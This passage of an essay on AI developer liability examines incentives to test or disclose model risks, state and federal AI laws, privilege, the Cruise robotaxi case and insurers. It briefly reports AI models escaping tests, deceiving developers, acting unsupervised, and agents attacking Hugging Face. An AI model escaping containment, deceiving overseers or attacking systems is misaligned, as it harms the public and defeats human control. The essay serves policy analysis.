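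The safeguards are relevant to whether OpenAI's claims were true, but OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, so they can't show that earlier assurances were accurate. The remark that no system is perfect is reasonable, but it is as general as the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and a parent wouldn't learn from it which dangers remain.

These are still allegations, and news reports mention no ruling on whether OpenAI deceived anyone. A state's claim is also easier to prove in some respects than an injured person's. Florida can win a deception claim by showing that a statement was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. If the medication patient sued for fraud, she would have to prove that she relied on a false statement and was injured as a result.

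Suppose the medication company had advertised "dosing advice you can trust" while its chief executive was writing in an essay that nobody understands how the assistant works. The patient could use the advertisement to explain why she followed the advice, but the essay alone would not prove the advertisement false, since many trustworthy medicines also have unknown mechanisms. She would have a much stronger claim if the company's own tests had found that the assistant recommended dangerous doses before the company ran the advertisement.

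## Whether liability rewards companies for not finding out

If the medication company had never tested its assistant for dangerous doses, the patient's lawyer would have no bad test results to find, so the law may seem to reward companies for not testing.

A company's decision whether to investigate its model is separate from its decision whether to publish what it does and doesn't know. It can study a model thoroughly and keep the results secret, and its chief executive can write candidly about opacity even if the company hasn't paid for any tests.

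### What a study is worth to the company

Suppose the medication company can pay $2 million for a study of its assistant before release. There is a 20 percent chance that the assistant has a serious flaw. If it does, the study will find the flaw and the company can fix it for $10 million. If the flaw isn't fixed, it will cause $50 million of harm.

Without the study, the expected harm is 0.2 × $50 million, or $10 million. With it, the expected cost is $2 million + 0.2 × $10 million, or $4 million. The study therefore saves society $6 million on average, but the liability rule determines whether the company saves anything.

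| Liability rule | Company's expected cost without the study | With the study |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $10 million | $4 million |
| Liability only for known dangers | $0 | $4 million |
| Negligence with a duty to test | $10 million | $4 million |

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm whether or not it knew of the flaw, so it has the same reason as society to run a study that could reveal the flaw. If it were liable only for dangers it actually knew about, it would have no financial reason to run the study. American courts generally also ask what a company should have known, but a court that rarely enforced the duty to test would come close to holding companies liable only for what they knew.

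If the company had a duty to test, skipping the study would be careless under Hand's formula, because the study and any fix cost $4 million on average and prevent $10 million of harm. But the table holds only if injured patients always win. They would have to prove that the company should have run the study and that the study would have found the flaw. If they could do so only 30 percent of the time, skipping the study would cost the company $3 million on average, which is $1 million less than the study and any fix. Running the study saves the company money only if patients would win more than 40 percent of the time.

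Opacity can make a study less valuable because the study may miss an existing flaw. If the study finds an existing flaw with probability d, the company's expected cost under strict liability, in millions of dollars, is 2 + 0.2 × [10d + 50(1 − d)], or 12 − 8d. This is below $10 million only if d is more than 0.25. Ordinary dose tests might well find a common flaw more often than that, but an experimental interpretability tool might not.

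A study is also worth less if nobody can fix what it finds. Suppose the company could avoid the harm only by withdrawing the assistant and losing $60 million in profit. A strictly liable company would keep selling and pay the $50 million, so the study would change nothing. If the company were liable only for known dangers, finding the flaw would cost it $50 million it would not otherwise owe. Developers that cannot reliably fix their models' faults therefore have more reason to avoid looking for them when liability covers only known dangers.

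### When the economic models hold

*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) analyzes in general terms how companies decide whether to investigate risks. According to *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014), Shavell found that strict liability leads companies to investigate as much as is best for society. The effect of a negligence rule depends on its details, such as whether the court considers the company's decision to investigate or only the precautions it took.

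A negligence rule can also lead companies to investigate too much, as Shavell and Louis Kaplow argued in another 1992 article, because a company that takes enough care does not pay for the harm that remains. Suppose the chance of a flaw is only 8 percent, and the $10 million fix would prevent $30 million of the $50 million in harm. Finding the flaw would save society an average of 0.08 × ($30 million − $10 million), or $1.6 million, which is less than the study costs. But if the company would owe nothing with the fix and the full $50 million without it, the study would save the company an average of 0.08 × ($50 million − $10 million), or $3.2 million, so it would pay for the study anyway.

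Strict liability produces the favorable result only if the company pays for all the harm it causes. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* similarly says that, in theory, liability gives companies an incentive to make safer products when damages equal the value of the harm. A startup with only $15 million can't lose more than that, so its expected loss without the study is 0.2 × $15 million, or $3 million. It would do better to skip the study and risk bankruptcy.

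Shavell's model also leaves out insurance and assumes that companies care only about average costs. Bajtelsmit and Thistle changed both assumptions and found that a company may then prefer not to know, even if the information is free. Suppose the study cost nothing but the fix cost $45 million. The study would reduce the company's expected cost from $10 million to $9 million, but would leave it with a one in five chance of a $45 million bill. Without the study, the company could buy full insurance for $10 million, and a cautious company might prefer that fixed cost. Insurers can restore some of the incentive to find out by charging a company more after large claims.

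### Judging a product by hindsight

Courts sometimes judge a product's design using information that emerged only after people had used the product. *Should Products Liability Be Based on Hindsight?* (Ben-Shahar, 1997) examines how this affects manufacturers who are unsure how harmful a new product will be. Its main example is asbestos, the product at issue in *Beshada*.

In the medication example, the effect of judging the company in hindsight depends on whether a study could have found the flaw before release. If one could, the company has the same incentive as under strict liability, and patients don't have to prove what it should have known. If no study could have found the flaw, the company has no useful study to run, but liability can still lead it to charge more, release the assistant to fewer people or pay for research into better tests, which was part of the New Jersey court's reasoning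 in *Beshada*.

Hindsight also affects what a company does after release, because a chatbot company itself collects much of the information that emerges later. Suppose the $50 million of harm would build up evenly over five years, and monitoring would reveal the flaw after the first year. The company could then prevent $40 million of harm with a $10 million fix. Strict liability would give it a strong reason to monitor. But if patients could prove their cases only with the company's own monitoring data, the company might save money by not collecting any.

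### Manufacturers who choose ignorance

Wendy Wagner, a law professor, believes that liability commonly rewards makers of toxic chemicals for not finding out about their products' harms. In a typical case, someone develops cancer decades after using a product and sues. The plaintiff has to offer research showing that the product can cause that cancer, but often only the manufacturer was ever likely to do that research. Wagner calls the result "immunity for ignorance" in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997).

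She objects that Shavell's result wrongly assumes that injured people have other sources of information. Suppose that without the company's study only 10 percent of injured people could prove what had hurt them. Even under strict liability, the company would then expect to pay $1 million if it did nothing and $4 million if it ran the study and fixed any flaw.

Wagner adds that the state-of-the-art defense does not reliably reward careful companies. If a judge or jury decides that a company's testing fell slightly short, the company loses the defense, and the plaintiff can use the company's own bad test results against it.

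Her argument depends on the harm appearing late, the plaintiff having to prove its cause, and nobody else doing the research. She accepts that it may not apply to immediate injuries, or to rare diseases clearly linked to one substance.

Wagner's argument fits gradual harm much better than it fits an overdose. A patient who overdoses falls ill soon after taking the dose and can show the court the conversation, so the company's ignorance gives it little protection. But if a man develops delusions after a year of talking to a chatbot, his family may be unable to separate the chatbot's influence from that of his illness, isolation or other reading. The developer may be the only one with enough data to compare large numbers of users.

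Outside researchers can at least question a public chatbot, whereas trade secrecy often prevents them from learning what is in a chemical product. But they generally can't see users' conversations or find out what happened to the users afterward. Wagner (2004) also argues that when the stakes are high, companies will spend money to discredit public research that suggests they are causing harm.

Wagner distinguishes questions that science cannot yet answer from those that nobody has paid to answer. She quotes an estimate that researchers would need six million rodents to show with 95 percent confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million. But a developer could usually pay to find out how often its model recommends a dangerous dose.

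### Evidence from chemicals

Wagner relies on a 1984 study by the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, which estimated that about 80 percent of the 48,523 largely unregulated chemicals in commerce had no toxicity information. The figure was 38 percent for pesticide ingredients and 25 percent for drug ingredients. Of 170 tests on the unregulated chemicals, 57 were inadequate.

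Among unregulated chemicals, 78 percent of those produced in amounts of at least a million pounds a year had no toxicity information, compared with 76 percent of those produced in smaller amounts. If the threat of lawsuits were a strong reason to test, manufacturers would probably have tested the widely used chemicals more, because those could injure more people.

People could sue the manufacturers of all these products, but regulators generally required safety tests for drugs and pesticides before sale. The figures therefore suggest that liability alone had not made most chemical companies test. They are much weaker evidence that liability discouraged testing, because the study did not compare companies under different liability rules.

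Companies had other reasons not to test. In the mid-1990s, testing whether one chemical caused cancer cost $2 million to $4 million. Competitors could use the results for free, and customers tended to assume that products were safe anyway. Wagner noted in 1997 that nobody seemed to have measured how liability affected testing for harms that appear late.

Wagner (2022), in *When a Corporation’s Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, proposes that liability rules should require companies to investigate harms they have deliberately not looked into. She builds on the legal scholar Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy", which would make companies fund the missing research. A court could, for example, order a chatbot developer to fund a study of whether long conversations make delusions worse. This would make ignorance less profitable, though a court would first have to decide how much suspicion justifies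 such an order.

### Whether to publish the results

A law requiring companies to publish what they learn about their products' risks can make them less willing to investigate. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modeled companies that each make a different product and can pay to learn how dangerous it is. Customers know the average danger. If disclosure is voluntary, customers can't tell whether a silent company has bad results or no results.

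Suppose half of all medical chatbots are harmless and the other half cause $100 of harm per user, so the average is $50. Half of the companies test their chatbots. If disclosure is voluntary, companies with good results publish them and companies with bad results stay silent. Two-thirds of the silent companies haven't tested, and the other third are hiding bad results. Customers therefore expect a silent company's product to cause (2/3 × $50) + (1/3 × $100), or about $67 of harm.

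A company with bad results gains from silence, because customers expect $67 of harm instead of $100. The option to stay silent also makes testing more attractive, since a good result reduces customers' estimate from $67 to zero and a bad one leaves it unchanged. With mandatory disclosure, a good result reduces the estimate from $50 to zero but a bad one raises it to $100, so a company has much less to gain from testing.

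Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives customers all the information companies have, but voluntary disclosure encourages companies to collect more. In their model, this also holds under negligence, because companies take enough care to avoid liability. Under strict liability, the disclosure rule makes no difference because customers know they will be fully compensated and don't need to worry about the danger, though that assumption is hard to accept for a fatal overdose.

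The result changes if customers can protect themselves. A strictly liable company then has a reason to publish even bad findings, because it pays less in damages if its customers are careful. The medication company would want patients to know that the assistant confuses two drugs with similar names, so they would check those answers with a pharmacist.

Companies that haven't tested are worse off under voluntary disclosure, because customers suspect them of hiding bad results and, in the model, they can't prove that they have none. A chief executive's essay on opacity wouldn't solve this problem, because it wouldn't show whether the company had bad test results. A list of the tests the company had and hadn't run, checked by an outside auditor, would be more convincing.

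The model also assumes that a disclosure affects only the company that makes it. When Dario Amodei wrote that nobody understood how AI models work, his statement applied to Anthropic's competitors too. Anthropic therefore probably lost fewer customers than it would have if he had made the admission about Claude alone.

### When it pays to speak

A published statement can also make a court more likely to find that the company had notice of a danger. Suppose the medication company hasn't run the study, so the expected harm is still $10 million, and the company is liable only if a court finds it had notice. If it says nothing, the chance of that finding is 10 percent, so its expected liability is $1 million.

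A public statement that the assistant may recommend dangerous doses raises the chance to 40 percent. If the statement protects nobody, the company's expected liability rises to $4 million. An essay that few patients read would have roughly this effect. The company might still publish it to attract researchers or win customers' trust, but those benefits would have to exceed $3 million.

If the company puts the statement on the patient's screen and this prevents half of the harm, its expected liability is 0.4 × $5 million, or $2 million. That is still $1 million more than if it had said nothing. The warning would reduce the company's expected liability only if it prevented more than 75 percent of the harm.

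The result is very different if the company already has complaints about dangerous doses on file. Suppose these complaints make the chance of a finding of notice 60 percent if the company is silent and 70 percent if it warns patients. Silence would cost it $6 million on average. A warning that prevented half of the harm would reduce this to $3.5 million, and even one that prevented 15 percent would save a little money.

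Punitive damages could make silence even more expensive. If a jury doubled the award to punish the silent company, its expected liability would be $12 million. Warning customers would then save money even if the warning protected nobody, provided that the jury did not also punish a company that had warned them.

Under strict liability, a company owes the same ordinary damages whether or not it had notice. If warning patients prevented half of the harm, the company would save $5 million, so it would still have a good reason to warn them.

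### Silence and early warning inside companies

Engineers are usually the first to notice a danger, and they may worry about how a plaintiff's lawyer will use what they write. In 2014 General Motors began recalling cars because a faulty ignition switch could turn off the engine and disable the airbags while the car was moving. In a 2008 presentation, the company had told employees to avoid words such as "defect" in their reports. An investigation the company commissioned found that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they thought the company's lawyers didn't want them to.

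AI developers can see similar risks in the suits against OpenAI, which quote the company's own technical reports and public statements. A cautious lawyer who read Florida's complaint might well advise researchers to write less. That could make it harder to sue over the models. It could also make the models more dangerous, because engineers who don't record a problem can't easily warn their colleagues about it.

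But silence did not save General Motors money. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths and paid out nearly $600 million, and the company paid another $900 million to settle a criminal case. An earlier recall would probably have prevented many of the deaths. One company's experience doesn't show how often engineers stay silent for fear of lawsuits, and other companies may have hidden dangers successfully.

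Research on doctors suggests that fear of lawsuits may discourage disclosure less than people think. In 2006, Thomas Gallagher and colleagues published a survey of 2,637 doctors in Canada and two US states, places they chose because malpractice law differs between the two countries. Doctors in both countries had similar attitudes to telling patients about errors, and those who thought a lawsuit more likely were no less supportive of disclosure. While 98 percent supported disclosing serious errors, only 58 percent said they had ever disclosed one. The survey measured what doctors said, which may differ from what they do.

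Telling patients about errors doesn't necessarily lead to more lawsuits either. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering them compensation when its care had been at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared claims before and after the change, using records from 1995 to 2007. For every 100,000 patient visits, new lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month and total claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52. The study had no control group, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the program may not have caused all of the decline.

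The hospital also told particular patients what had gone wrong and offered to pay them. A chatbot developer could do something similar by contacting users who had received a dangerous answer. The Michigan results are much weaker evidence about general statements that a model is opaque, because those statements give an injured person neither an explanation nor compensation.

Evidence about whether liability makes products safer is also disputed. In a separate Harvard Law Review article, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) reviewed research on cars, small aircraft and a childhood vaccine and found no good evidence that lawsuits had made them safer. According to Hylton (2013), they concluded that the case for product liability is weak for a wide range of products. Hylton also cites John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky's reply, *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. Accident rates also depend on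 regulation and on how people use a product, so they can't show whether manufacturers tested more because they feared lawsuits.

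## Laws that require, reward or penalize disclosure

Some laws require developers to publish information about the dangers of their models, and several bills would protect developers from lawsuits in return for disclosure. These rules affect what a company writes down, and therefore what an injured person can later show a jury.

### Warnings to investors

US securities law required Anthropic to describe its risks in its S-1, and SEC rules discourage generic warnings that could apply to any business. Buyers of the shares can sue under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 if an S-1 contains an important false statement or omits a fact that investors need to avoid being misled. They do not have to prove that the company was dishonest or even careless.

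A warning can mislead investors if it describes something as a possibility after it has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, which had warned that security flaws could harm its business but had not mentioned one it had already found in its social network, Google+. A developer whose models have broken out of a test therefore has good reason to tell investors so, as Anthropic did.

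Securities law penalizes companies for hiding a known problem, but a broad admission of opacity carries almost no legal risk, because investors rarely sue a company for overstating its problems. Companies therefore have a reason to include many general warnings.

The medication patient could sue under section 11 only if she had bought shares. But securities law would not stop her from offering the company's risk factors as evidence in her injury suit. Jurors might give the warnings less weight because the law required them, but they would still be the company's own statements.

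### State laws on frontier models

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

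SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model. The law does not require a developer to publish how often its chatbot recommends dangerous doses, or whether anyone understands how the chatbot works. An injured patient might get more use from the requirement that the developer list the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them.

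Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Legislators added the exception late and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. A developer's admission that it does not understand its model is probably honest and reasonable, so the exception would cover it. A promise that safeguards will work would qualify only if the developer had some basis for it.

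The state can also penalize a large developer for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise less. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. The group's complaint would have been much weaker if OpenAI had promised only to "consider" such risks. The legislature listed ten subjects that a framework must address, but the company decides how specific to be about each. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, lists the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices that California now has to make.

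SB 53 does not stop a plaintiff from using the published documents in an ordinary injury suit. The California Legislature wrote that the act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". A developer can redact trade secrets and some other sensitive material but must keep the full version for five years, so a plaintiff will know to ask for it.

Violating SB 53 could also make a negligence claim easier to win. California courts generally presume that a defendant was careless if it violated a statute and thereby caused the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent. The victims of an AI-driven cyberattack might be able to use this presumption, but the medication patient could not, because SB 53 does not address overdoses.

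Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Legislators narrowed several categories of incident to those that cause harm. If a model breaks out of a test without hurting anyone, the incident may not count unless the model deceived its developer in a way that materially increased the risk of catastrophe. The public cannot obtain these reports through a records request, but a plaintiff could demand the company's own copy.

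After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. But the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A company that expects to be sued has a reason to hand over as little as it can, but the state made the alleged stonewalling part of its complaint.

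New York's RAISE Act (distinct from the RISE Act, a bill in Congress) takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, including a false statement, and up to $3 million for later ones. The original limits were $10 million and $30 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). A new state office will also be able to write more detailed rules, which could leave companies less room to be vague (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

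Illinois has passed a similar law with the same penalties. From 2028 it will also require outside audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. An auditor can catch a company that does not follow its framework, but will have little to check if the framework contains only general aims.

New York and Illinois expressly bar private suits over violations of these laws, while California's act has no comparable clause, as WSGR Data Advisor points out. Such a clause stops a patient from suing over a late or misleading report. It probably does not stop her from showing the report to a jury in a negligence case, though courts have not ruled on this.

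Supporters see disclosure as a way to learn enough to write better rules later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument is reasonable for laws about catastrophes, but these laws will produce little evidence about ordinary injuries.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires more disclosure than the American laws, though mostly not to the public. The maker of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data and keep technical documentation for regulators. It must also give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. Makers of the most powerful models must test them for "systemic" risks and report serious incidents.

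Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine them for giving incorrect or misleading answers to its requests for information. A company with €20 billion in revenue could be fined up to €600 million, which makes a false answer far riskier than a false statement under SB 53.

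The duty to inform business customers is the most likely to matter to an injured patient. If the medication company had licensed its model from a larger developer whose documentation called the model unreliable on drug doses, the medication company would have had notice before its first sale, and the developer could blame it for ignoring the warning. If the documentation had mentioned only "unpredictable outputs", the medication company could reply that it had learned nothing useful. A specific admission therefore helps the developer more than a vague one, although the patient may still be able to hold both companies liable under the EU's product liability rules.

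### Immunity in exchange for documents

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, the RISE Act, in June 2025. It would protect a developer from civil liability when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses its product to serve a client and the product makes an error. To qualify, the developer would have to publish two documents before release and keep them up to date:

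- a model card, which describes the training data, tests, intended uses and limitations
- a model specification, which contains the system prompt and other instructions that shape the model's behavior

It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and the ways it fails. The immunity would not cover recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud.

The medication patient would be unaffected, because she used the assistant herself. If her pharmacist had used it and passed on the dangerous dose, she could sue the pharmacist, but she could sue the company only if it had been reckless or had not published the required documents. A written admission that the assistant sometimes recommends dangerous doses, which would normally be evidence of notice, would help the company qualify for immunity. The chief executive's essay would not help, because it identifies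 no particular limitation.

Under the bill, a company that discovers a new and serious kind of failure has 30 days to update its documents. If it learned of the dosing problem on March 1 and published nothing, it would still be immune from liability for an injury on March 20, unless its silence was reckless. It would lose its immunity for an injury on April 10 if the missing update caused that injury.

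The duty to update starts only when the company discovers the failure, so a company that stops looking for failures may have nothing to update. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the model card to be at least as rigorous as those of the company's peers. That standard is weak if the peers' model cards are weak, and courts since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) have refused to treat industry custom as conclusive proof of reasonable care.

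The documents that the RISE Act would require developers to disclose would contain instructions written by people and test results. They would not explain how a model's weights produce an answer, so a completely opaque model could qualify under the bill. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* nevertheless presents the bill as making developers open the black box.

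Senator Lummis denies that the bill creates blanket immunity. Her office wrote in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that professionals would remain responsible for checking an AI system's output and standing behind their advice. That is sensible when a pharmacist can look up a dose in seconds, but less so when a doctor uses a model to detect things she cannot. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which tentatively endorsed the bill, objected that a company could decline the offer and keep its specification secret. He also worried that 30 days was too long and that companies would black out too much.

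AIP's bill tracker for the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025 lists no cosponsors and no action since the bill's introduction. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill also called SB 3444, would give developers broader protection in exchange for less disclosure. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly if it published a safety protocol, followed it, and published a report on each model. Critical harms include the death or serious injury of 100 or more people through a chemical weapon, or through the actions of an unsupervised model that would be crimes if a person committed them.

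A careless developer could therefore owe compensation to one injured patient but nothing to the families of 100 people killed by its agent. The protocol would need to include only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests. The developer would not have to publish that summary if it did not reasonably foresee any material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated. This exception comes close to rewarding a developer for failing to notice a difference, although plaintiffs could argue that the failure was unreasonable.

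OpenAI backed Illinois bill SB3444, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. One of its executives later called that support an oversight and said the company had never supported the liability shield, according to Askhoma's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. In May 2026, the bill went back to the committee that assigns bills, and it has not moved since (Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*).

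### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a 2025 Senate bill from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers in federal court. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product would not work against such a claim.

Several of the bill's clauses would limit what a developer could gain from opacity. The bill defines a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product", so a developer could not avoid a design claim by arguing that sycophancy emerged during training and nobody chose it. Jurors could also infer a defect without proof of a specific one, much as they can under the malfunction doctrine.

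Plaintiffs would still need to show a reasonable alternative design in most design cases. In warning cases, they would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it given the scientific knowledge of the time, so developers could still raise the state-of-the-art defense.

The bill would make confident claims riskier, but it would not reward a company for publishing anything. A developer would be liable if it made a "positive statement" about its product, the product did not live up to it, and someone was hurt as a result. The medication company's advertisement for "dosing advice you can trust" might qualify, but its chief executive's admission that nobody understands the assistant would not, because it contains no promise. Of the bills in Congress, AI LEAD would do more to discourage false reassurance, while RISE would do more to encourage specific documentation.

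Durbin argues that lawsuits will force companies to design with safety in mind (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). That depends on whether injured people can win and whether liability makes products safer, on which the evidence is disputed. The Hawley-Durbin bill would apply to harm that occurred before it became law, which Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* describes as a possible due process problem. A developer that wrote candidly about its model's opacity in 2024 could then face claims that did not exist when it published.

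Two more senators cosponsored the bill in March 2026, but PolicyRisk's *S2937* lists no votes on it. Like the RISE Act, the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

Lawmakers put forward other proposals in the autumn of 2026:

- Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, in both civil and criminal cases (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).
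- Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).
- A Senate draft would create a federal duty of care and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on its wording, it could displace the disclosure rules in California, New York and Illinois.

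### What safety reviewers write down

Most of what a company knows about its model is in internal reviews, which have little legal protection from disclosure. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), however, a federal trial court refused to let a plaintiff see the minutes of meetings at which hospital staff had reviewed a patient's death. The judge thought doctors would not criticize each other's work frankly if lawyers could read the minutes later. This protection became known as the self-critical analysis privilege.

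Few courts have been willing to extend the self-critical analysis privilege, which shields a company's internal reviews from disclosure in lawsuits. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted the minutes of a ship's safety committee. The federal appeals court for the western states ordered the company to hand them over, reasoning that companies have many other incentives to hold routine safety reviews, including avoiding lawsuits. California's courts cannot create new privileges, and a state appeals court rejected this one in 1996. Statutes protect some hospital reviews, but no similar law covers AI developers.

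Attorney-client privilege is stronger, but it covers less than engineers may assume. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege protects what employees tell a company's lawyers to help the company get legal advice, but not the underlying facts. If an engineer tells a lawyer that the medication assistant failed 12 of 5,000 dose questions, the patient cannot obtain the message, but she can still obtain the test results and question the engineer under oath.

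Hiring an outside expert through a law firm does not always protect the expert's report from disclosure either. After a data breach in 2019, the bank Capital One had its lawyers commission a report from a security company. A federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the plaintiffs, partly because the bank would have wanted a similar one for business reasons anyway. The bank had also shared it with about 50 employees and four regulators.

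Lawyers have responded by discouraging written reports. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who work on data breaches. They found that lawyers often told investigators to leave out recommendations or write no report, which made it harder for companies to learn from an attack.

The same habit could do more damage at an AI developer. An engineer who understands a machine can often reconstruct why an old design failed. A developer that cannot explain its model depends heavily on records of how earlier versions behaved in tests, so a missing report may be hard to replace. A statute could protect reviewers' opinions and recommendations while leaving test results available to plaintiffs. Engineers could then criticize a release more freely, and the company still could not hide a dangerous result.

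### Cruise and the price of an incomplete account

On the night of October 2, 2023, a car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Cruise's early statements to journalists and its first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The next day, employees played a video of the crash to California officials but did not point out the dragging. Cruise later hired a law firm, which found that internet problems had probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video. It also found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before one of these meetings.

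California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented the crash. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about 900 people. It paid about $2.1 million in penalties: $112,500 to a California regulator, $1.5 million to NHTSA, and $500,000 to settle a federal criminal charge of submitting a false report. It also reportedly paid the woman between $8 million and $12 million.

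General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Concealment was only one cause, since the state had also found the cars unsafe and General Motors blamed the time and money needed to compete. But a complete account on the first day would have removed one ground for the suspension and the basis for the criminal charge.

Cruise did not need to understand its software to tell officials that the car had dragged a woman. An AI developer could also report what its model did without being able to explain why. But the developer might risk less by staying silent, because a chatbot company, unlike Cruise, generally does not need a permit to operate. A developer with no permit to lose may treat a $1 million penalty as an ordinary business expense.

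### Insurers that will not cover AI

Insurers can also penalize applicants for withholding information. An applicant has to answer the insurer's questions, and in California the insurer can generally cancel a policy from the start if the applicant concealed an important fact, even unintentionally. The medication company would therefore have good reason to tell its insurer about complaints of dangerous doses.

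But some insurers would rather not cover AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, made optional exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026. An underwriter at another insurer, Mosaic, told the newspaper that generative AI models were too much of a black box.

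An insurer can cover a product without knowing how it works, but it needs a reasonable estimate of the number and size of claims. If the medication assistant reliably caused about 40 injuries a year at $1 million each, an insurer could charge somewhat more than $40 million. If the number of injuries might be anywhere from 5 to 500, the insurer would have to charge far more or refuse coverage.

Insurers also worry about many claims arriving at once. Car crashes are mostly independent, but thousands of businesses may use the same model, and one bad update could injure customers of all of them in the same week. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not 10,000 losses from the same failure.

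A general admission of opacity gives an insurer a reason to exclude the product but no data for setting a price. Measurements of the product's performance are more useful to the insurer. In 2025 some insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover, developed by the startup Armilla, for losses from chatbots that perform worse than expected. If a chatbot gave correct answers 95 percent of the time when the insurer assessed it and later fell to 85 percent, the policy could pay for the resulting losses. To buy such a policy, the medication company would have to test its assistant and show the insurer the results.
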